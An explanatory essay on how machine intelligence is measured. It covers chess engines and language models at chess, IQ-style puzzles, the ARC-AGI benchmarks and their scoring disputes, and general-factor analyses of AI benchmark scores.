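DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, then built AlphaZero, which started with the rules of a game and no human examples. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search uses these to concentrate on the most promising sequences of moves. AlphaZero played against itself, and training then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The better network made the search stronger, which produced better games to learn from.

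AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional engines, in a match whose results were published in 2018. It won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. This was a return to the selective search whose loss McCarthy regretted, although AlphaZero used far more computation on each position.

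The same method also learned to play Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than the best existing programs. Deep Blue lacked this kind of generality. But DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each game, and the chess network couldn't play Go at all. To add a fourth game, someone would have had to supply its rules and train AlphaZero again. So although the learning method was general, each network it produced was as narrow as Deep Blue.

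### Chollet's definition of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can raise it as far as they like by building in their own knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. Deep Blue's engineers mostly built in knowledge, while DeepMind relied on training data. AlphaZero's chess network learned from about 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day around 12,000 years.

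Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. For each task, the measure is roughly

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

averaged over the tasks, with more weight on the tasks and skill levels that matter more. Priors are whatever the system already knew that helps with the task. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty is high when the test situations require a solution that the system couldn't simply have carried over from training. If two beginners reach the same chess rating, one after a thousand games and the other after a million, Chollet's measure ranks the first as more intelligent, while the rating treats them as equals.

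The definition is hard to apply because Chollet measures all three quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that would do a certain job, and no general procedure can find that length. So nobody can calculate Deep Blue's intelligence in this sense, but the definition can still guide test design, as it did for Chollet's ARC puzzles.

Chollet's measure also leaves out computing power. A system that tried billions of possible solutions for each puzzle could appear to learn very efficiently because it needed few examples. He acknowledges that one could also count computation, time or energy, but this might change how systems rank.

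A deeper disagreement is whether to measure efficiency at all. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, with no deduction for prior knowledge. A system that had learned nearly every human skill from enormous amounts of data would do very well by their standard and perhaps badly by Chollet's. A patient who needs a diagnosis has good reason to prefer Legg and Hutter's measure, while Chollet's matters more to someone who wants to know how a system will cope with a task unlike anything in its training. Deep Blue would rate low by both definitions, because it had one skill and no way to learn another.

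### Language models that were better at other things

By 2025, general-purpose language models could write working software and answer difficult science questions, but most of them played chess very badly.

Kolasani and colleagues first tested 44 models against an opponent that chose its legal moves at random. The models could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Models without special training in step-by-step reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 72% of them because they failed to follow the instructions, for instance by repeatedly attempting invalid moves. OpenAI's GPT-4o rarely had that problem, but it drew 27 of its 30 games, usually because it couldn't checkmate its opponent within the limit of 100 moves a side. The 15 reasoning models won 45% on average. One of the best, OpenAI's o3 at its low reasoning setting, then played a chess engine and earned a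 rating of 758, compared with 611 for the average Chess.com user.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and much less capable model, had apparently played better. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) repeats a 2023 estimate that put its rating at about 1750. In that experiment the model continued a written record of the game, a format common in the text that language models learn from. Kolasani and colleagues gave their models no history of the game, so part of the difference may come from the format.

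How often a model attempts illegal moves also depends heavily on the test. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) ran more than 800 games among 13 models. In an earlier 2025 version, a small model the team had trained on chess attempted illegal moves 31% of the time without a list of legal moves and 0.2% of the time with one. In one mode, 51% of o3's answers were in a format the software couldn't read, and only 1.6% were illegal moves. A rating from such games partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions.

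In August 2025 the data science platform Kaggle held a knockout tournament between eight language models, which o3 won by beating xAI's Grok 4 in all four games of the final. The Spectator called the play woeful, although most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification. Magnus Carlsen estimated o3's rating at about 1200, according to *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026). In December 2025 no leading model could find the best move in as many as 40% of the positions in Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025). Five human players, most with ratings between 1700 and 2400, found it in 40% to 75% of a slightly harder sample.

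Newer models are much stronger, but how much stronger depends on whom one asks.

| Model | Source | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (low) | Kolasani and colleagues, December 2025 | 758 |
| GPT-5.5 | *ChessBench* (2026), July 2026 | 1119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | *ChessBench*, July 2026 | 1149 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bhaskar and colleagues, October 2026 | 2201 |

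The last two ratings come from *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026). Each model played 32 games against eight engines, and the researchers placed the results on the rating scale of the website Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730 in fast games. With so few games, each rating has a standard error of roughly 90 points, so Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 could be due to chance. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra by then, and the newest models may well play better.

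Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings on the two tests differ by 1,052 points. On a single Elo scale, a player with that lead would be expected to score 99.8%. The tests use different scales and probably different instructions, but illegal moves may explain a lot of the gap. *ChessBench* multiplies the share of a model's moves that are legal by the share of its games without any illegal move, and Gemini's result is 0.81, so up to 19% of its games contained an illegal move. Forfeits alone could hold down a strong player's rating if its opponents are weak. A player that forfeits 19% of its games can score at most 81%, which corresponds to a rating at most 252 points above its opponents', however well it plays the rest.

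*ChessBench* also reports that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised the share of its moves that were legal from 8% to 73%. Anyone who knows the rules could choose a legal move from such a list every time. A beginner's rating therefore means something different for a language model than for a human. A human beginner makes legal but bad moves, while a model may play well for a while and then try to move a piece that is no longer there. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, a strong amateur describes a game in which OpenAI's o4-mini played almost perfectly for 15 moves before it lost track.

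Language models that play chess better do seem to be more capable in general. Reasoning models beat the others by a wide margin, and the leading models of 2026 play far better than those of 2025. But companies may also have trained their models on chess, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of the improvement came from that training.

Bhaskar and colleagues showed that a small language model can get its chess skill from a separate network. They connected the model to a network that already played at a nearly superhuman level, and trained the combination to choose moves and explain them. It reached a rating of 2697 with roughly a thousandth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as the leading models. That is about 500 points above Gemini, but few people would conclude that the combined system is more intelligent than Gemini. When the researchers left out the chess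 network, the rating after the first stage of training fell from 1782 to 514.

### Why engine ratings don't extend the human scale

*LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* gives Stockfish a rating of 3,653 in March 2026, on a list compiled from games between engines. Carlsen's highest rating was about 2,880. The two scales are barely connected, so the 770-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much better Stockfish is.

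Chess ratings can be compared only among players who have played each other or share opponents. Linking the engine list to human ratings would require strong players to play many serious games against current engines, which they rarely do. Kasparov later wrote that real competition between humans and machines ended soon after the 1997 match, and that a phone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue. Human rating scales don't match one another either, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns readers not to compare Chess.com ratings with those of the international federation.

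More games would not help much. If Stockfish were 770 points stronger than Carlsen, he could expect about 1.2 points from 100 games. If it were 1,120 points stronger, he could expect about 0.16. A score of zero would be quite possible in either case, and it would give only a lower limit on the rating difference. A match between humans and a top engine could therefore show that the engine is far stronger, but could hardly measure the gap. The rating formula may also be inaccurate for gaps this large, since people have checked it mainly on games between players much closer in strength.

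An engine's rating also depends on the computer and time limit as well as the program. Among the opponents that Bhaskar and colleagues used, Stockfish was rated 1978 when it could examine 10 positions per move and 860 points higher, at 2838, when it could examine 3,000, and a person has no equivalent setting.

The relation between chess rating and IQ in human players does not extend to chess programs. Among humans, 100 rating points go with about 1.3 IQ points. At that rate, Stockfish would have an IQ about 28 points above the average tournament player's, but it can't read the questions on an IQ test.

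## IQ-style puzzles given to AI systems

The best language models now score close to the maximum on Mensa Norway's online IQ test, a set of 35 pattern puzzles. The journalist Maxim Lott regularly gives models this test for his website, TrackingAI. Pulse's *The Smartest AI Models of 2026* (2026) reports a top score of 145 in April, shared by Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and a version of GPT-5.4 Pro.

For a person, an IQ of 145 is a rank among people of the same age. A model has no age group, and test publishers don't include models in the samples they use to set the scale. An IQ of 145 for a model means only that it answered about as many questions correctly as a person with that IQ would.

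A person's IQ score is interesting mainly because it predicts other things. Human abilities correlate, so someone who scores high on pattern puzzles probably also has a large vocabulary and learns new jobs quickly. The same inference for a model would require measurement invariance, meaning that a given score reflects the same ability in machines as in people. Nobody has shown this, and some results suggest that it doesn't hold. In June 2025, TrackingAI gave OpenAI's o3 a score of 133 when the puzzles came as written descriptions and 86 when the model had to look at the pictures. A 47-point drop from reading descriptions of puzzles to seeing them would be very strange in a person. The ten highest scorers that month all worked from text, according to Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025).

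A formal check would be hard to carry out because it needs scores on the same tests from large samples of people and of models. Many models are closely related because a few companies trained them on similar text, so a hundred of them provide much less information than a hundred unrelated people.

### Published and unpublished questions

Mensa Norway's questions are on the open web, so a model's training data may include them or discussions of their answers. AI researchers call this contamination. To check for it, Lott wrote a second set of questions and kept them offline. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 published questions right in 2024, well ahead of earlier models, and also outscored them on the unpublished set.

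Scores fell on the unpublished questions. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* reports that o3 scored 136 on the published set and 116 on the unpublished one. Grok-4 Expert Mode scored 136 on the published set and 126 on the unpublished one, according to AIgazine's *Grok4 Expert Mode scores 136 on AI IQ tests*. Contamination would produce such gaps, but so would a harder second set or a conversion that gave fewer IQ points for the same number of correct answers. Testing a large group of people on both sets would show which explanation is right. Until then, the unpublished score is safer to quote, and the order of the models is more trustworthy than any of their scores.

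The published test is also no longer useful for ranking the best models because it has reached saturation, meaning that they score too near the ceiling to be told apart. Analytics Vidhya's *IQ of AI* reports a score of 147 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, but Mensa Norway's scale stops at 145, so that score must be extrapolated. It also contradicts Pulse, which gives 135 as the highest score of 2025 and describes the rise to 145 as exponential.

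### Three tests from neuropsychology

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, looked more closely at where people and models differ. Their benchmark, NeuroCognition, adapts three tests that psychologists use on people:

- Matrix puzzles show a three-by-three grid of patterns with the last one missing. The picture version uses shapes, and the text version uses strings of letters, digits and symbols.
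- In the box search, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token, which then moves to a box that hasn't held it yet. The score is the share of tokens found, multiplied by the share of guesses that weren't avoidable mistakes, such as reopening a box known to be empty. The hard version has 12 boxes and two kinds of token.
- In card sorting, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number without knowing which of these counts. After five correct answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is five divided by the number of guesses it took.

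The researchers tested ten models from 2025. Models see a record of all earlier moves, so the fairest comparison is with people who could see that record too.

| Test-taker | Matrix puzzles, text | Matrix puzzles, pictures | Hard box search, text | Hard box search, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43% | 81% | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 28% | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 22% | 0.87 | 0.005 |
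| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 10% | 0.99 | 0.005 |

Grok 4 Fast did no better on the picture version of the matrix puzzles than the 12.5% expected from guessing, although it beat the average person by 26 points on the text version. The best model on the picture version, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, scored 49%, compared with 81% for people in an earlier study of the same puzzles. Models came closest to people on card sorting, where people averaged 0.84. The other human figures are rough because the text puzzles had only nine participants and the other two tests had eleven, mostly in their twenties.

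Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people struggle to remember the state of the box search, while models struggle to use information they already have. The claim about people fits the data well, because their average rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The claim about models seems too strong. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no avoidable mistakes in the hard text version, so they could use information they were able to read. On the hard picture version, Claude Sonnet 4 named boxes that didn't exist in about 83 of its 144 guesses. That is a failure to read positions off a grid, and it would hide any ability the model had to plan.

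The study also compared how the test versions ranked in difficulty for each test-taker. Any two people's rankings were usually similar, with a median rank correlation of 0.79. The rankings for GPT-5 (0.72) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.79) matched people's about as closely as people's matched one another's. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative, so some did relatively better on versions where people did worse. This is the kind of result one would expect if measurement invariance failed, though it isn't a formal test of invariance.

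### Defining AGI by a map of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose a way to assess AI using human psychology without calculating an IQ. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this definition testable, they use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human abilities behind most modern IQ tests. It has g at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge below it, and about 70 narrow abilities at the bottom.

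The definition gives equal weight to ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

The ten separate scores are more useful than the total. A system with full marks on everything except long-term storage would get 90% yet forget each day's work by the next morning, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. Their approach avoids part of the problem with IQ because each ability is required in its own right, whether or not it predicts the others. But it still relies on the assumption from human testing that a few short tests can stand for a broad ability. This works for people because those who pass the tests can usually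 do similar things. A model may pass the tests included in the definition and fail at very similar tasks.

A month later, Reddy (2025) argued in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* that applying this map to language models is a category error. Reddy doesn't discuss the AGI definition, but the argument, if correct, would undermine that definition.

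Reddy gave models questions on four of the broad abilities and scored each answer twice, once by exact match with the expected answer and once by having a language model judge whether it contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two scores correlated at only 0.175. On the knowledge questions, every model got 100% by exact match but 25% to 62% from the judge. Reddy takes this disagreement as proof that human categories don't fit machines.

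A fault in the scoring is a much more likely explanation. In Reddy's example, a model names the capital of France in a long sentence, which fails the exact match but passes the judge. The knowledge scores show the opposite pattern. Under the rubric as printed, correct and incorrect answers both score 1.0. The abstract describes exact-match accuracy on knowledge as close to zero in one sentence and as perfect in the next. The IQ scores also conflict with the judge's ratings. The judge rated Claude 3 Opus above Gemini 2.5 Flash on all four abilities, yet Opus's IQ came out as 85 and Gemini's as 121.

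On quantitative questions, models averaged 71% when the judge scored their answers and 26% when they were scored by exact match, probably because exact matching marks correct but wordy answers wrong. The gap is a good reason to score answers more carefully, but it has no bearing on whether machines have human-like abilities.

The "theorems" in Reddy's paper add nothing to the data. In one, Reddy writes a model's general factor as an unspecified function of its training data, architecture, prompts and text processing, then concludes that it shares nothing with human g. Reddy had already assumed that conclusion in choosing the causes. Another proposition is that a mind can't fully evaluate a mind that works on different principles. The reason given, that it can understand the other only through its own concepts, restates the claim. Reddy also calculates a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰ that eight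 models would all get 50 knowledge questions right, which treats every answer as a coin flip. If each model had a 99.9% chance of knowing each answer, the probability would be 67%.

The doubt about human categories is reasonable all the same, and the NeuroCognition results support it much better than Reddy's do.

### A puzzle meant to resist training

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) to test for it. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the rules use only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so memorised facts shouldn't help.

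The first example in one of the public training puzzles is a pair of grids. The first grid is six squares by six and black except for six green squares, which form two small diamonds, each around a black square. In the second grid, those two black squares have turned yellow. A natural guess is that a black square turns yellow when it has green on all four sides, and the next example also fits this guess.

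Later examples refute it, because the green lines enclose larger areas and the whole area turns yellow, including squares with no green neighbour. Where an outline has a gap, the inside stays black. The rule that fits every example is that a black square turns yellow if every path from it to the edge of the grid crosses green. Most people would call this filling in the closed shapes.

The organisers keep the test puzzles secret, so a developer can't train a system on the answers. But anyone can write thousands of similar puzzles and train a system on those. Practising on similar puzzles raises people's IQ scores too, and a system can be trained on far more of them than any person could attempt.

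### The grid puzzles of 2019 and 2025

The first version of the ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, came out in 2019. How easy it is for humans depends on who is tested, though its organisers often describe it simply as easy. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study of 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles.

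AI systems made slow progress on ARC-AGI for five years, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. That December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on unpublished puzzles, at a cost of $2,680 for 100 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. With 172 times as much computing, o3 reached 87.5%, which would have cost about $4,600 a puzzle at the same price per unit of computing. By November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reached 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

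ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It keeps the grids but makes the rules harder to find, for example by combining several rules or making one depend on the context. Usually nine or ten people tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept it only if at least two solved it within two attempts. Every puzzle is therefore solvable by humans, but no one person had to solve them all. The average participant scored about 60%. If each person had an independent 60% chance of solving each puzzle, at least two of nine would solve it 99.6% of the time. A model that scored 70% would therefore do better than the average participant but still be 30 points below the "human" score of 100%.

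The new version was hard for AI at first. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the winning score in that year's contest as 24%, at about $0.20 a puzzle. Commercial models scored higher but cost more. According to ARC Prize, in December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30.

A year later ARC-AGI-2 was also close to saturation, with GPT-6.2 scoring 95.8% in November 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of that year's contest, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% with a system that ran without internet access, and that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the main prize. Costs had fallen too. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both versions at a cost per task that *OpenAI GPT-5.6* (Alberto) calls negligible.

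### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and must explore, work out the goal, learn how the game behaves and plan a series of moves (Chollet, 2026). One game is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. People with no preparation solved all the games, while the best AI system scored below 1%.

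These percentages aren't shares of games solved. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²,

with a maximum of 1 and more weight on later levels. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the person gets 1% for finishing the level. Alberto reads GPT-5.6's 7.8% as fewer than one game in ten, but a model that finished every level with 3.6 times the human number of actions would also get 7.8%.

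The early models really were bad at the games, though. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays of two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified the immediate effect of an action but drew the wrong conclusion about how the whole game worked.

The score also depends on which human standard is used. The Decoder describes the standard as the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* uses the median player among those who finished the level, which is easier to match. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 15, a model that took 15 would get 44% by the first standard and 100% by the second.

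Scores rose quickly from July 2026, and much of the argument since then has been about the test setup. Under ARC Prize's standard setup, the software discards a model's private reasoning after each action, and the model keeps only the notes it wrote down. The alternative setup uses the memory features that each company offers its customers.

| Model | Standard setup | Company's own memory features |
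|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Claude Fable 5.2 is eleven points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one column and two points behind it in the other. OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model scored 38.3% when rerun with its reasoning kept and its older context summarised. That is nearly five times 7.8%, so the tripling in the title probably refers to a different set of games. Chollet replied that software made for the benchmark is not allowed but that general settings open to all customers are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

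OpenAI has the stronger argument when models are compared with people, who don't forget their reasoning between moves. The standard setup treats all companies alike, but it partly measures how well a model takes notes. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with its reasoning switched off and 17.5% with a little reasoning, which would be odd in a pure test of reasoning.

Playing the games is still expensive for a machine. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817. The set it played has at most 110 games, since 25 of the 135 are public, so each game cost at least $170. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

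### What success on ARC showed

The organisers saw the first breakthrough as a real change in what AI could do, because o3 could adapt to a puzzle it hadn't seen, while earlier language models mostly reproduced patterns from their training data. They were careful not to call it AGI. Critics thought laboratories were now optimising for the test itself. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic, and OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on most of the public training puzzles.

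Both readings are partly right, but small specialised systems show how little general ability a good ARC score requires. ARC Prize gave a 2025 award to a network with about 7 million parameters that scores around 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It beats GPT-4o by about 40 points on ARC-AGI-1 but can't write a sentence. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that scored 13% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, uses no neural network and costs a small fraction of a cent per puzzle. They regard this as evidence that symbolic programs can have some fluid intelligence. It could equally be evidence that a well-chosen set of tools for grids can solve part of the test. The winning system of 2025 relied heavily on artificial practice puzzles, an example of near transfer.

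ARC-AGI-2 seems to measure something that other visual puzzles also measure. Haznitrama and colleagues found that models' scores on it correlated at 0.87 with their scores on the team's picture matrix puzzles. But only six models had both scores, and without Gemini 3 Pro the correlation falls to about 0.65.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from the previous record of 7.8%, and ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed the model after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. The critics' best evidence comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, on which Opus 5 only tied with two other models and improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but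 scored below its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, although Witness is one person's test and can't show whether Anthropic did that.

The organisers believe the skills needed for ARC-AGI-3 are the same ones that let AI systems solve open problems in mathematics in 2026. Faisal reports that they cite OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. This is less convincing because GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, when it scored 7.8% on the games. Either the standard setup badly understated its ability, or a model can do research mathematics without being good at unfamiliar games.

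The rise from below 1% to 100% in eight months therefore exaggerates the growth in general ability. The squared formula kept the early scores very low, the memory features added up to 48 points, and developers had time to practise on this kind of game. Some of the gain must be real, because the test games were secret and GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that the model is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. It plans a fourth version of the test for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

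## Whether AI benchmarks share one general factor

Language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate positively, as people's scores on mental tests do. In a comparison by Epoch AI, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Benchmarks from the same field, such as two coding tests, correlated at 0.79, and those from different fields at 0.68, so a test's subject made little difference. Correlations this strong imply a large general factor. Researchers disagree about what causes it and whether it is splitting into separate factors as models improve.

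### How a table of scores becomes a factor

The calculation is the one psychologists use for people, with models in place of test-takers:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale every column to an average of 0 and an SD of 1. Each benchmark then has a variance of 1, so K benchmarks have a total variance of K.
3. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. Ten benchmarks make 45 pairs.
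4. Find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. Its variance divided by K is the share of variance it explains.

The second principal component is the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, the first component explains a share of

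r + (1 − r)/K.

The first principal component of four benchmarks explains 80% of the variance in their scores when every pair correlates at 0.73. It would still explain 25% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, and this minimum is higher when there are fewer benchmarks.

Part of that 80% isn't shared. Kearns (2025) explains in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that principal component analysis does not account separately for errors specific to one benchmark, such as those from confusing instructions, while factor analysis does. Factor analysis treats each score as a loading times the factor, plus an error, as psychologists do with IQ subtests. The correlation between two benchmarks should then equal the product of their loadings, and the factor's share of the variance is the average squared loading. For the same four benchmarks, that share is 73% instead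 of 80%. Percentages from different methods, or from different numbers of benchmarks, are therefore not directly comparable.

### One factor in large samples

Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. Scores on 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. They had expected separate factors for reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge, as in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, but the data instead fit a general factor plus one narrower factor for reading and specialist knowledge. They described the general factor as achievement rather than intelligence because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign of fluid reasoning.

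*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in people. Models on a leaderboard differ enormously in overall quality, and a wider range raises correlations, so the higher figure for models doesn't mean that their abilities are more unified. A group of children aged 5 to 15 would also show a very strong general factor in their raw scores, because the older ones would do better at nearly everything.

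The factor also appears on harder tests. Haznitrama and colleagues analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including science questions, programming and competition mathematics, and found a single factor that explained 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

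That factor comes mostly from text, so it may not extend to vision. When the same team gave ten models matrix puzzles as pictures, the models' scores correlated at only 0.09 with their averages on standard benchmarks. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the true correlation could be substantial.

An earlier study by Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors among 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* treats this as a conflict with the single factor found by Ilić and Gignac, and attributes it partly to a lack of variety in the tests. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because Burnell's comprehension factor correlated with the other two at 0.43 and 0.51. Psychologists placed g above the broad abilities in humans because of similar correlations between them.

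### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turns the shared factor into a single running score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It works much like a chess rating, with benchmarks as the opponents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Epoch can therefore compare models that took different tests, provided that enough other models took both.

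Like a chess rating, the index has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A benchmark's slope shows how wide a range of models it can separate. ARC-AGI and WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. For a model to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, its index score must rise by about 13 points, compared with about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models near that difficulty and worse at separating models far from it.

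The current version of the index gives each model a best estimate and a 90% range. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near either end reveal little about capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses this approach to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

The index can't prove that a general factor exists, because its formula gives each model only one capability score. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its field, and that developers can inflate a model's score by optimising for the benchmarks. It also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 155 overall and 160 in mathematics does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model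 with 160 overall. But according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the way these indices are fitted makes them unsuitable for comparing long-term progress between fields, so they can't show whether abilities are diverging.

A better check is to look for patterns that a single number misses. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance, and the second was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on the second component did well at operating computers and office software but badly at video questions and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models. Epoch filled in many missing scores with averages from similar models, which may exaggerate patterns like this.

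### Krakauer's evidence that the factor is weakening

If models are specialising, the general factor should weaken over time, and a high overall score should become a poorer guide to any particular task. Krakauer argues this has happened. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the scores are missing. The comparison over time uses the 22 models with complete results on four tests: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs).

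| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share explained by first component | Share that 5% of shuffled tables exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | Not tested |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | Not tested |

Krakauer attributes the peak to every company building larger versions of the same kind of model, and the fall to new designs, reasoning models and tool use. The pattern resembles Spearman's law of diminishing returns, in which scores on mental tests correlate less among people with higher ability.

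The 64% figure is extremely weak evidence because it comes from only four models. With four models and normally distributed scores, the correlation between two unrelated tests is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1. If four tests were unrelated, the first component would explain between 50% and 67% of the variance on average. So 64% is about what one would expect if there were no general factor, but one unusual model could also produce it when the factor is strong.

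Krakauer tests the components in an appendix, but excludes the last period because it had too few models, and calls that period's two-factor structure a descriptive observation. The test shuffles each column of scores 10,000 times, which destroys any real correlation, and accepts a component only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component in 95% of the shuffled tables. The first component passed in all seven analyses. Even with seven models, it had to explain more than 64% of the variance to pass.

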